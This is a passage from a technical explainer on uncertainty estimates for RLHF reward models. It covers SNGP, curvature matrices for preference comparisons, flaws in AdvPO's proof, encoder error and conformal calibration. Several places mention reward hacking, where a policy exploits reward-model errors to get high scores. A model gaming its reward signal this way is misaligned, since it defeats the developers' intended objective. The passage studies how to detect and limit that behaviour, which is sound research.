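L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖,

with L₁ and L₂ positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse, since inputs that are far apart must have embeddings that are some distance apart. The upper bound prevents trivial changes to the input from moving the embedding a long way.

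Many networks, including transformers, consist of residual blocks, which map an input x to x + g(x). If g changes by at most α times the change in its input, with α below 1, then adding g(x) can't completely cancel the difference between two inputs. Each block therefore multiplies the distance between them by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) shows that after K blocks the factor lies between (1 − α)ᴷ and (1 + α)ᴷ.

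Developers use spectral normalisation to keep α small. At each training step, they estimate the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scale the matrix down if that factor exceeds a set limit.

The guarantee is weak for deep networks. With α = 0.5 and only ten blocks, the encoder could shrink some distances by a factor of about 1,000 and stretch others by a factor of 58. Implementations can also leave some layers unconstrained. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that SNGP, the method of Liu, Lin and colleagues, does not constrain the batch-normalisation layers common in image networks, and that in trained networks these layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to around 12.

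SNGP stands for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, and it changes the last layer as well as the encoder. It replaces the embedding e with D new numbers (D is here a count, not the Mahalanobis distance),

φ(e) = √(2/D) · cos(We + c),

where W and c are random and stay fixed. The model then fits a linear layer to φ and computes the variance with a matrix of the same form as M, in which each training example carries a weight that depends on its predicted probability. The dot product of φ(e) and φ(e′) is approximately exp(−‖e − e′‖²/2), so it is close to zero unless the embeddings are near each other. All the vectors φ have length close to 1, which removes the effect of embedding length.

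The plain width ignores gaps in the data. Suppose a hundred training embeddings lie at (10,0) and another hundred at (0,10), with none in between. With λ = 1, each group has a width of 0.10. The midpoint (5,5) is far from both groups, yet its width is only 0.07. This narrow width is right if the true score is linear, because the midpoint's score is then the average of two scores that the data determine well. If the score is not linear, the data provide little information about the midpoint. A Gaussian process with the exponential kernel would give it a width close to the maximum.

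The random features only approximate that Gaussian process, and van Amersfoort and colleagues show where the approximation fails. They fitted SNGP to one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle. The interval was wide in the gap with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as narrow there as where the data lay. This happens because a linear model has a fixed number of weights, and enough data can determine all of them even if none of it comes from the gap. Likewise, if a reward model's training embeddings have even a slight component in every direction, more data of the same kind shrinks the plain width towards zero for every input.

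In tests by Liu, Lin and colleagues, SNGP was competitive with ensembles at recognising unfamiliar photographs and chatbot requests, the latter classified with the language model BERT. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) later judged that no method based on distances between embeddings was competitive with ensembles, and suggested feature collapse as a possible reason. However, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, matching an ensemble's quality with close to the computation needed to run one network. The survey adds that SNGP does not reflect the uncertainty that arises because training could settle on any of several quite different solutions.

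Spectral normalisation also regularises the network, so even where it helps, preserved distances may not be the reason. To separate these explanations, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) measured how well networks kept nearby inputs in order of distance when trained with spectral normalisation, without it, or with a different regulariser. Spectral normalisation changed how well the networks preserved distances much more than the other regulariser did, which makes the two explanations hard to separate statistically.

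Text also raises the question of which distances to preserve. Inserting "not" into an answer changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase may change every word and keep the meaning. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) assumes a distance that is positive only between inputs that differ in meaning. Spectral normalisation controls distances between the network's input vectors, which need not match differences in meaning.

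*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applied SNGP to a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one. The researchers trained the model on 6,766 preference pairs and sent the comparisons it was uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger language model acting as judge. Their baseline was the same kind of model without the Gaussian-process layer, which tests whether the layer reduces accuracy. Testing for collapse would require measuring whether answers unlike the training data still get embeddings unlike the training embeddings.

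### Wrong labels

Even with a perfect encoder, the interval's width would not reflect the quality of the labels, because M depends on where the data lie and not on the ratings. The widths do not show, for example, whether annotators disagree more about poetry than about arithmetic. A rating entered ten times by mistake counts in M as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Consistent rating errors are the most serious, because more data narrows the interval around the wrong score. Suppose the true score of (1,0,0) is 2, but annotators overrate such answers by one point on average, perhaps because the answers sound confident. With 100 ratings and b = 2, the interval is 2.97 ± 0.20, which excludes the true score. The theorem behind the interval does not apply, because it assumes that the noise averages zero, but this violation can't be detected from M. Another 9,900 ratings with the same bias would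 narrow the interval to 3.00 ± 0.02.

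## What changes when the training data are comparisons?

So far, annotators have rated each answer on a numerical scale. For real reward models they choose between two answers to the same prompt, and under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of their choice depends only on the margin

m = w·e_chosen − w·e_rejected = w·Δ,

where Δ is the chosen answer's embedding minus the rejected one's. Whatever the two embeddings have in common cancels in Δ, so the labels carry no information about how the head should weigh it.

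### The curvature of the preference loss

In ridge regression, M is half the second derivative, or curvature, of the loss. The more sharply the loss curves in a direction, the better the data determine the weights there. The same holds for comparisons, with a different loss:

Σ −log σ(w·Δ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the slope of −log σ(m) is −(1 − σ(m)). The gradient of the loss is therefore

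−Σ (1 − σ(m)) Δ + λw,

and differentiating once more gives the curvature

H_σ = λI + Σ σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) ΔΔᵀ.

This is the difference matrix H = λI + Σ ΔΔᵀ with a logistic weight on each ΔΔᵀ term. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses the inverse of this weighted matrix as the covariance in a last-layer Laplace approximation, which treats the head's weights as Gaussian around their fitted values.

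If p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, the logistic weight is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability. The weight has a maximum of 1/4, which it reaches only when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.20 at a margin of one point, 0.05 at three points, and 0.007 at five. Comparisons with predictable outcomes get little weight because they provide little information about the size of the margin. Ten annotators would most likely all choose the better answer whether it leads by three points or by five.

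Unlike M, the weighted matrix depends on the labels, because they determine the fitted margins. The weighting can greatly increase the width. Suppose λ = 0.001 and the training data contain a single comparison in some direction, with a Δ of length 1. The fitted margin is about 5.2, and the width for that difference is 12.7, compared with 1.0 without the logistic weight. The larger width is more sensible, since one label shows which answer somebody preferred but hardly anything about how strongly they preferred it.

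Even so, people often leave the weights out. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove their results for H_σ but use the plain sum H in the practical version of their algorithm, which repeatedly picks new pairs for annotators to label. The weights depend on the fitted head, so the algorithm would have to recompute the whole weighted sum each time the head changes. With H, it only has to add one ΔΔᵀ for each new comparison. *RewardUQ* omits the weights for the same reason.

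Leaving out the weights makes the intervals too narrow unless a larger radius compensates. In directions with plenty of data, the weighted width is twice the plain one if all the margins are zero, and 4.7 times the plain one if they are all three points. In directions without data, the two widths are equal. If every comparison had the same margin, a larger λ and a larger radius would correct for this exactly. Real margins vary, so the plain matrix overstates how much information the easily predicted comparisons provide.

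### A bound for comparisons

The ellipsoid for numerical ratings has a counterpart here. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a fixed encoder and a true score that is exactly linear in the embedding. They take ŵ to be the best-fitting head among those with length at most B, and they let L be the greatest length of an embedding. Their theorem divides the sum over comparisons by their number n. Multiplied out to match H, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

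‖ŵ − w*‖_H ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²),

where C is a constant that they do not compute, and

γ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)).

This γ is the smallest logistic weight that any comparison could have, because scores between −LB and LB can differ by up to 2LB. (The theorem as printed has LB in the exponents, but the proof gives 2LB.)

The proof compares the loss at ŵ with the loss at w*. The curvature is at least γ times ΣΔΔᵀ, so it adds to the loss at ŵ an amount at least proportional to γ times the squared error in the weights. The loss at ŵ is no higher than at w*, so the slope at w* must be steep enough to offset this increase. That slope is a sum of embedding differences, each multiplied by the noise in its label, which is the gap between the label and its expected value. With high probability, the slope's length, measured with H⁻¹, is at most a multiple of √(d + log(1/δ)). Dividing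 by γ gives the first term of the bound.

The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the range of the scores. It is about 9.5 if true scores lie between −1 and 1, about 405 if they lie between −3 and 3, and about 22,000 if they lie between −5 and 5. Some of this growth reflects a real difficulty in estimating large margins. At a margin of six points, there is a 78% chance that a hundred annotators would all choose the better answer, and a unanimous vote could not distinguish a margin of six from a margin of ten. But the bound applies the worst-case weight to every comparison, including those between answers of nearly equal quality.

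Keeping the logistic weights avoids much of this waste. Das and colleagues measure the error with H_σ, and their radius grows only as B^(3/2) when embeddings have length at most 1. The exponential factor then appears in the widths, and only in directions where the training comparisons were one-sided. Converting to plain widths gives a factor of at most √(1/γ) rather than 1/γ, or about 20 instead of 405 for scores between −3 and 3. They believe that no method can avoid this square root in a guarantee about scores rather than preference probabilities. Their bound also holds when earlier labels influence the choice of later pairs, whereas the theorem of Zhu and colleagues assumes the pairs are fixed before labeling begins.

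Both theorems assume that the comparisons are independent, but pairs taken from the same ranking are not. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, for example, had annotators rank K answers to a prompt and took K(K − 1)/2 pairs from each ranking. Zhu and colleagues show that a head fitted to such pairs still converges on the true weights, but their bound tightens with the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. If H sums over all six pairs from each ranking of four answers, the noise part of the radius must be √6, or about 2.4, times as large.

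### Why the argument leads to H and not M

AdvPO, by Zhang and colleagues, also trains on comparisons, but it computes its widths from a different matrix, M, which sums e eᵀ over the chosen and rejected answers separately, as if annotators had rated each one. Their theorem gives an ellipsoid in the M norm. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, and even under that assumption its proof has a gap, which appears when you expand the gradient.

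Zhang and colleagues write the condition for the fitted weights (without a regulariser) as a sum over individual answers:

Σ [(p_c − 1)·e_chosen + p_r·e_rejected] = 0,

where p_c and p_r are the probabilities that the fitted model gives to the chosen and the rejected answer being preferred. In this form, each answer seems to contribute evidence of its own. But the two probabilities add up to 1, so p_c − 1 = −p_r, and the bracket collapses to

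−p_r·(e_chosen − e_rejected) = −(1 − σ(m))·Δ.

The next quantity in the proof, G(w), measures how far the model's probabilities under weights w are from the true ones. It also has one term per answer, and it collapses in the same way:

G(w) = Σ [σ(w·Δ) − σ(w*·Δ)]·Δ.

By the mean value theorem, each bracket equals s·Δ·(w − w*), where s is the slope of the logistic function at some margin between the two. Therefore

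G(ŵ) = (Σ s·ΔΔᵀ)(ŵ − w*).

Only differences appear in the matrix that connects G to the error. If every s is at least some fixed positive number, the rest of the standard argument bounds the error in the norm of ΣΔΔᵀ. Adding the regulariser then gives an ellipsoid defined by H.

To get an ellipsoid in M, the proof needs ‖ŵ − w*‖_M to be at most a constant times the length of G(ŵ). This would be true if the probability for each answer depended only on that answer's embedding, because each term would then contribute e eᵀ. With comparisons, it can fail. If the error in the weights lies along a direction in which the answers of each training pair never differ, G(ŵ) is zero however large the error is in the M norm.

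### The two matrices on one example

Suppose the training data are 100 pairs, each with one answer at (1, 0.5) and the other at (1, −0.5), and λ = 1. Each pair adds diag(2, 0.5) to M. Its difference is (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on which answer the annotator chose, and either one adds diag(0, 1) to H. Therefore

M = diag(201, 51) and H = diag(1, 101).

| Vector | Width from M | Width from H |
|---|---|---|
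| (1, 0), a single answer | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1), a difference between two answers | 0.14 | 0.10 |

M gives a narrow interval for the answer (1, 0) because 200 training answers had a 1 in the first position. But the 1s cancelled in every pair, so no label depended on the first weight. H gives a width of 1, the maximum for a vector of this length, which is correct because the data do not constrain the first weight.

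For the difference (0, 1), M errs the other way and gives an interval 41% wider than H does. It can never be much worse than that in this direction. For any pair, with s now standing for the sum e_chosen + e_rejected,

ΔΔᵀ + ssᵀ = 2(e_chosen e_chosenᵀ + e_rejected e_rejectedᵀ),

so M = λI + ½ΣΔΔᵀ + ½Σssᵀ. In every direction M is therefore at least half of H, and its width is at most √2 times the width from H. There is no limit the other way. Wherever the two matrices disagree by a large factor, the interval from M is the narrower one.

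Applying M to differences does not solve the problem. Suppose the first number in the example is 1 for polite answers and 0 for rude ones, and that both answers in every training pair were polite. If the policy writes a polite answer, (1, 0), and a rude one, (0, 0), their difference is (1, 0). M gives this difference a width of 0.07, while H gives it 1.00, and no annotator compared a polite answer with a rude one. Policy training can easily change a property that never varied within a training pair. AdvPO compares the policy's answers with reference answers, so it already computes the width of a difference, but it still uses M.

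*RewardUQ* trains its ensembles with a loss whose curvature does resemble M. The loss includes a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero. Without the penalty, ensemble members could add different constants to their scores, and this meaningless variation would count as uncertainty. For a linear head, the penalty adds terms in ssᵀ to the curvature. If the penalty's coefficient is 1/8 and the margins are close to zero, the total has the same form as M, up to scale and the choice of λ. A narrow interval for (1, 0) would then come from a convention about where scores should be centred, not from annotators' evidence.

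### What comparisons leave undetermined

For a linear head, if v is perpendicular to every Δ in the training data, the weights w and w + v give the same probability to every label. The freedom to add a constant to all of a prompt's scores is one case of this. Topic, language and difficulty are often properties of the prompt, so both answers share them. The shared part of the two embeddings should mostly cancel in Δ, though probably not exactly, because a transformer mixes prompt and answer together.

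Theorists usually remove this freedom by assumption. Zhu et al. and Das et al. both require the true weights to sum to zero. This works in the simplest case, where there is a single prompt and the embedding has one position per answer, with 1 for the answer being scored and 0 elsewhere. Each weight is then the score of one answer, and the condition removes exactly the freedom to add a constant to every score.

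To inform the difference between two answers, the comparisons must still connect them, either directly or through other answers. If annotators compare A with B and B with C a hundred times each, then with a small λ the width is 0.10 for the difference between A and B and 0.14 for the difference between A and C, which nobody compared directly. If D was compared only with E, the data contain no information about the difference between A and D.

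With general embeddings, the sum-to-zero condition can add information that is not in the data. In the example with 100 pairs, it would force the first weight to equal the negative of the second, although nothing in the labels connects the two.

Zhu and colleagues also consider a better remedy, subtracting a reference vector from every embedding before computing the width. In their example, a prompt has two answers with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0). The width for the first answer grows without limit as λ approaches zero, because the comparisons do not constrain the first weight. Subtracting (1, 0) changes its vector to (0, 1), and the width stays at or below 1. They suggest using the most common embedding in the data as the reference. However, a single vector cannot cancel offsets that vary between prompts, while the embedding of another answer to the same prompt can.

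### Intervals for differences

The natural interval for a reward model trained on comparisons is therefore

ŵ·(e − e′) ± b·u(e − e′), with u(e − e′) = √((e − e′)ᵀH⁻¹(e − e′)),

where e and e′ are the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument applies to this vector exactly as it did to a single embedding. For the two answers in the example, each score on its own has a width of 1.00, while their difference has a width of 0.10.

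Most uses of a reward model depend only on differences between scores, so giving up intervals for single scores loses little. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring answer to one prompt. In policy training, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. Single scores matter when developers compare answers across prompts or discard every answer below a fixed score, but comparisons within prompts provide little basis for doing either.

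Some training algorithms compute the relevant difference explicitly. They generate a group of answers to each prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score. A positive result makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Ono and colleagues derive the uncertainty of this quantity from the Laplace approximation. If ē is the average embedding of the group, the standard deviation is

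√((e − ē)ᵀH_σ⁻¹(e − ē)),

and dividing the result by it gives the probability that its sign is wrong. Suppose the second weight in the example is 0.1, so that annotators have only a slight preference for (1, 0.5), and the group consists of the two training answers. The better one scores 0.05 above the average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The probability that it really belongs below the average is about 31%. Uncertainty about the first weight, which dominates the interval for each single score, has no effect on this figure.

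*RewardUQ* bounds preference probabilities by combining the intervals for the two answers' scores. The highest plausible margin is the top of the first answer's interval minus the bottom of the second's, and the lowest is the bottom of the first's minus the top of the second's. The resulting interval has half-width b·(u(e) + u(e′)), which is never less than b·u(e − e′), the half-width computed directly from the difference in embeddings, and is often far more.

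With b = 2 and a fitted margin of 1, the two methods give very different results for the training pair in the example:

| Method | Interval for the margin | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Combining two single-score intervals | 1 ± 4.0 | 5% to 99% |
| Interval for the difference | 1 ± 0.2 | 69% to 77% |

The combined interval is twenty times too wide because it pairs scores that no single head could produce. The top of the first answer's interval requires a high first weight, while the bottom of the second answer's interval requires a low one. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and here the two scores have a correlation of 0.995. Treating the scores as independent would ignore the covariance and still give a half-width of 2.8.

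Ensembles can avoid the same mistake by taking the difference within each member first and then measuring how much the differences vary.

*RewardUQ* also counts a prediction as confident only if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. When the widths of the single-score intervals come from H, a pair can fail this test even if it is clear from the data which answer scores higher. In the example, the two intervals overlap until the scores are four points apart, although the interval for the difference excludes zero once they are 0.2 apart.

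## What does the guarantee assume when the encoder is a trained network?

The argument for the interval assumes that label noise has no influence on the embeddings and that the true score is exactly linear in them. Neither condition holds automatically for a reward model, because developers normally train the encoder and the head together on the same preference labels. AdvPO justifies the interval with a theorem from research on neural networks in bandit problems.

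### The theorem and its source

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues covers a reward model that is infinitely wide and has a positive definite neural tangent kernel matrix. With probability 1 − δ, it then gives

|r*(x, y) − ŵ·e| ≤ b·u(e) + const,

where r* is the true score and u(e) comes from M.

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer. The tangent kernel compares two inputs by taking the gradient of the network's output with respect to all of its weights at each input, then computing the dot product of the two gradients. It indicates how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. The kernel normally changes during training, but in an infinitely wide network with suitable scaling it stays fixed, because each weight moves so little that the output is a linear function of the weight changes, and the mathematics of linear regression therefore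 applies.

The kernel matrix contains the kernel value for every pair in a set of inputs. If it is positive definite, no input's gradient is a weighted sum of the others, so for any set of scores, some change in the weights gives these inputs those scores. Positive definiteness is a mild condition when the inputs are all different.

The theorem adapts a result from *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen et al., 2020). The paper's algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, applies LinUCB to a network's last hidden layer and retrains the encoder at intervals (every 100 rounds in the paper's experiments).

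People were already using such combinations without a proof. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared many methods for Thompson sampling, in which an algorithm draws one plausible set of weights at random and acts as if it were correct. One, the neural-linear method, trains a network and then fits a Bayesian linear regression to its last layer. According to Xu and colleagues, the comparison found that learning features separately from estimating uncertainty improved performance.

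The proof for Neural-LinUCB assumes a network very unlike a reward model. To match the guarantee for linear bandits over T rounds, it requires about T³ units per layer. The experiments ran for 15,000 rounds, which would require more than three trillion units, but used only 2,000. The proof also keeps the encoder's weights extremely close to their random starting values, so the encoder hardly learns anything. AdvPO's proof also starts from random Gaussian weights, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. Zhang and colleagues reply that earlier work on tangent kernels in language models made similar assumptions and was effective. That is a reason to try the interval, but it does not prove that the inequality holds for any particular reward model.

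### The term called constant

The constant in the theorem stands for error in the encoder. Write ψ for the encoder's weights, and ψ₀ and w₀ for the starting values of the encoder and the head. Xu and colleagues show that for some ψ* near ψ₀,

r*(x) = w*·e(x) + w₀·∇e(x; ψ₀)(ψ* − ψ₀).

The second term, ε(x), varies with the input because it contains the gradient of the embedding of x. It is the part of the true score that the head w* cannot produce from the embedding. AdvPO's proof bounds ε, and the bound appears as "const" from then on.

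The equation alone is little evidence that the embeddings are good. Its proof works for any w*, even one with all weights zero, because ψ* is chosen to account for whatever the head leaves unexplained. The important quantity is the size of ε, and its bound is small only if the head already explains the true scores well.

The equation also holds only for a finite list of inputs. This doesn't limit the bandit problem, because the list contains every action the algorithm will ever consider. For a reward model, the list would have to include answers the policy has not yet written.

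A wider network does not make ε disappear either. With m units per layer, the gradient grows as √m while the distance from ψ₀ to ψ* shrinks as 1/√m, so the two effects cancel. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two actions. They assume that the gradients for two inputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. Under that assumption, the difference between the two values of ε vanishes as m grows, which would justify treating ε as a constant.

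This assumption conflicts with the kernel being positive definite. If λ₀ > 0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, the squared distance between the gradients of two inputs must be at least of order λ₀m. The multiple assumed to be fixed therefore has to grow as √m, and the difference in ε may not vanish. AdvPO's theorem omits the extra assumption.

Zhang and colleagues drop the constant when they compare answers. This doesn't change the order of the upper bounds, because the same number is added to each. But the encoder's error can differ between answers, so an answer with a smaller width can have a larger possible error. Suppose b = 2, one answer has width 0.1 and an encoder error of 1.0, and another has width 0.3 and an encoder error of 0.1. Judged by width, the first answer is more reliable, but its score could be wrong by 2 × 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.2 points, compared with 2 × 0.3 + 0.1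 = 0.7 points for the second.

Dropping ε is harmless if ε is small compared with b·u(e), or if it tends to be large where the width is large. The second condition may often hold, since training has corrected the encoder least on unfamiliar answers. It fails under feature collapse, where an unfamiliar answer gets an embedding similar to those of familiar answers. Policy training makes this case more important, because a penalty on the width discourages answers with wide intervals but not answers that score well because of ε.

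Encoder error also distorts the fitted weights. With numerical ratings, it adds a third term to the error in the head:

ŵ − w* = M⁻¹Σηe − λM⁻¹w* + M⁻¹Σεe.

Xu and colleagues include this term, so their ellipsoid is off-centre by an unknown amount. AdvPO's proof takes its ellipsoid from a theorem that assumes scores are exactly linear, and it omits the term.

In the M norm, the extra term can be as large as √n·ε_max, where ε_max is the largest encoder error on the n training answers. With 100,000 answers and ε_max = 0.05, the term can reach 15.8. It is multiplied by the answer's width, so at a width of 0.2, which is about typical for training answers in the 4,096-dimensional example, the score could be off by another 3.2 points. Collecting more data does not reduce this possible error, because the term grows as √n while the widths shrink as 1/√n.

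This worst case occurs only if the errors line up with the embeddings. Defining w* as the head that best fits the true scores of the training answers makes the term almost vanish. But ε is then small on average only for answers like those in the training data, and a policy may produce very different ones.

### An encoder fitted to the same labels

The ellipsoid also assumes that label noise is independent of the embeddings. Even if the relationship is perfectly linear, an encoder trained on the labels doesn't meet this condition, because training can fit the embeddings to the noise in those labels.

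In an extreme case, suppose annotators flip a coin for each of 100 comparisons, so every true margin is zero. A large encoder memorises the results and gives each chosen answer the one-number embedding +1 and each rejected answer −1. With λ = 1, the fitted head gives every training pair a margin of about 4.5. The difference matrix is H = 401, so with b = 2 the interval is 4.5 ± 0.2. Adding the logistic weights widens it to 4.5 ± 1.7. Both intervals exclude the true margin of zero because, from these embeddings alone, the coin flips look like 100 consistent judgements.

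Real training stops well short of this. Zhang and colleagues made at most three passes over the data and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. That limits memorisation but does not make the labels independent of the embeddings.

Developers can solve the problem by splitting the data. They train the encoder on one half of the comparisons, freeze it, and then use the other half to fit the head and build the matrix. The encoder is then fixed before the second half is used, but each part of the model learns from half as much data.

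Another solution is to freeze the pretrained encoder. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes a last-layer Laplace approximation for a head of about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model. The approximation covers only the head because the curvature matrix for all the parameters would be too large to store. An encoder that isn't trained on the labels cannot fit their noise, but it also doesn't adapt to the task, so ε is probably larger.

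### Is the head the main source of error?

Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining gives the encoder general features. As support, they cite experiments in which researchers froze a network and retrained only its last layer on a smaller dataset that lacked a misleading correlation. This made the network much more robust to that correlation. They also cite work in which language models fine-tuned on noisy labels from a weaker model still classified well once researchers fitted a new last layer to correct labels.

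Such results are good evidence that an encoder can retain the information needed for better predictions even when its head uses that information badly. They also support using the interval, which widens for answers that break a correlation in the training data.

But the retraining experiments measure classification accuracy, and an encoder can support accurate classification even when ε is a large fraction of a point. They also test the encoder on inputs that the researchers chose, not on answers that a policy found by searching for high scores. A more direct test would be to freeze a reward model's encoder, collect reliable ratings of the policy's answers, and fit the best possible head to them. The head's remaining error on new answers from the same policy would show how much of the problem lies in the encoder.

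In experiments on three datasets, Neural-LinUCB accumulated less regret, meaning reward lost through poor choices, than NeuralUCB, an algorithm that computes uncertainty from all the network's weights. The comparison is imperfect because the full matrix for NeuralUCB required too much computation, so Xu and colleagues kept only its diagonal. They suggest this as one reason for NeuralUCB's worse results.

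For reward models, a result by Ono and colleagues separates the two sources exactly. They consider an answer's advantage A, its score minus the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. Let ē be the group's average embedding, J the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the encoder's weights, and J̄ the group average of J. Their Proposition C.1 gives the sensitivity of A to all the parameters as

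‖∇A‖² = ‖e − ē‖² + ‖(J − J̄)ᵀw‖².

The first term comes from the head and the second from the encoder. Neither can be negative, so an analysis of the head alone can understate the sensitivity but not overstate it. To a first approximation, the smallest parameter change that flips the sign of A has length |A|/‖∇A‖. If A = 0.6 and the head and encoder parts of the gradient have lengths 3 and 4, the full gradient has length 5. Flipping the sign then takes a step of about 0.20 if only the head changes, but about 0.12 if all the parameters can change.

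Suppose a Bayesian regression treats the encoder's weights as uncertain as well as the head's, with the network linearised around its trained weights. The variance of a score is then at least as high as in the head-only regression with the same prior on the head, so the interval is at least as wide.

The proposition doesn't establish whether the two analyses rank answers alike, so Ono and colleagues tested this. They generated eight summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts, scored them with a one-billion-parameter reward model, and computed the head-only radius |A|/‖e − ē‖ for each summary. Then they added random noise to every parameter of the reward model and recorded how often the sign of A stayed the same across ten such changes. The noise had a standard deviation of 10% of the typical size of the values in each weight matrix. The rank correlation between the radius and how often the sign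 stayed the same was 0.72. It was 0.67 when they added noise to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before they enter the network.

So the radius, which depends only on the head, predicts a good deal about the whole network. But it differs from u(e) because it uses no training data and allows the head to move equally far in every direction, whereas the ellipsoid from M or H is narrow where data are plentiful. Some of the correlation must also come from the numerator, because a large advantage is hard to reverse under any disturbance. And a score that is stable under random noise can still be wrong if the reward model firmly learned the wrong thing.

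### How developers choose the radius

Since the theorem gives no usable number for b, Zhang and colleagues tune b². They try 1, 5, 10 and 15, which correspond to radii between 1 and 3.9. A radius that is too small may leave the true head outside the ellipsoid, while one that is too large makes policy training so cautious that the policy hardly improves. They monitor the average uncertainty of the policy's answers during training and, every 100 steps, the average reward of its answers to held-out prompts. They keep the value that stabilises the uncertainty late in training and gives the highest held-out reward.

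In ordinary use, that reward can only be the proxy reward, whose reliability is in doubt, so any warning has to come from the uncertainty curve. When Ono and colleagues ran AdvPO for comparison, they searched the same four values but picked the one with the best win rate according to the gold model. That is a fair way to compare methods in an experiment, but developers training on real human preferences have no gold model.

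The Neural-LinUCB experiments used a tuned multiplier of 0.02 on the width. On the smallest of the three problems, which has nine features, the theorem's formula gives a multiplier of more than 7 after 15,000 rounds, over 350 times the tuned value, assuming a noise level of 1/2 and δ = 0.05.

A tuned radius can still improve a policy, but tuning doesn't measure coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true score. Nobody can therefore attach a probability to the interval. A radius of 3.9 might give 99% coverage on one reward model and 60% on another.

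### Intervals with stated coverage

One way to get the stated coverage is to use the approximate distribution of the fitted head in large samples. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) do this for annotators of unequal reliability in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. In their model, an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(s·(r_A − r_B)), where s depends on the annotator's age, education and other characteristics. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, an annotator with s = 2 chooses A 88% of the time and one with s = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. Liu, Lu and Sun fit s and the head together.

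As the number of comparisons grows, the error in the fitted head approaches a Gaussian distribution, and the 95% interval is

ŵ·e ± 1.96·√(eᵀVe),

where V is the estimated covariance of the head's weights. If every annotator had s = 1 and developers knew this, V would be the inverse of the logistic-weighted matrix H_σ with λ = 0. Having to estimate s makes the interval wider. The multiplier of 1.96 now has a definite meaning, although it applies to one answer at a time.

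Liu, Lu and Sun checked the coverage on simulated data with three features. For scores at four chosen inputs, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score about 92 to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons, 92% with 400 and 95% with 600. The simulation satisfied the assumptions because the true score was set to be linear in known features.

The application to language models is much more demanding than the simulations. It uses embeddings of 2,048 numbers from OPT-1.3B, a pretrained model, and 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, 80% of them for training. The training set has about 17 comparisons for each weight in the head, compared with 67 in the smallest simulation and 200 in the largest. The theory assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows, so it gives little assurance at this ratio. Coverage is also hard to check in this application because nobody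 knows the true scores of real answers.

The theory also assumes that the training comparisons vary in every direction of the embedding space. This assumption fails if the embedding encodes a property that paired answers always share.

These intervals can also be too wide to show which of two answers scores higher. Liu, Lu and Sun compared answers from two language models to 805 prompts and declared a tie whenever the interval for the difference included zero. With ties counted as half a win, the first model's win rate was 50.4%, or only six more wins than losses. The half-width is 1.16 in both examples they print. Some of that width probably comes from treating the two scores as independent, which ignores their covariance.

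Conformal calibration is a different approach, which drops the assumption of linearity. In its simplest form, developers set aside some answers with numerical ratings that neither the encoder nor the head has seen. For each one they compute

|y − ŵ·e| / u(e),

the radius that would just have been large enough to include the rating y. To get 95% coverage from 999 held-out answers, they sort these ratios and use the 950th smallest as b. If a new answer comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its rating falls inside ŵ·e ± b·u(e) with probability at least 95%.

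The guarantee holds for any encoder, even if the score is far from linear in the embedding, because the held-out ratios include the encoder's error. Using held-out data also removes the problem of an encoder fitted to its own labels. If the width is a poor guide to the errors, coverage stays correct but the intervals are wider than necessary. However, the interval covers the noisy rating rather than the true score, and the 95% is an average over answers, so coverage could be 99% for common questions and 70% for rare ones.

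Calibration is harder with comparisons, because a choice between two answers doesn't give a score difference to use as y. In experiments with a gold model, researchers can use the difference between its scores for the two answers. With human labels, they could have many annotators compare the same pair and estimate the difference from the share who prefer each answer, though this would be expensive.

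Policy training undermines both approaches in different ways. The large-sample interval does not require new answers to resemble the training answers. If the true score is linear in the embedding, the only uncertainty is in the head, and V can be used to compute the resulting uncertainty for any embedding. But the interval loses its protection against ε, which may grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Like any single-answer interval, it is also not valid for answers that a policy found by searching for high scores.

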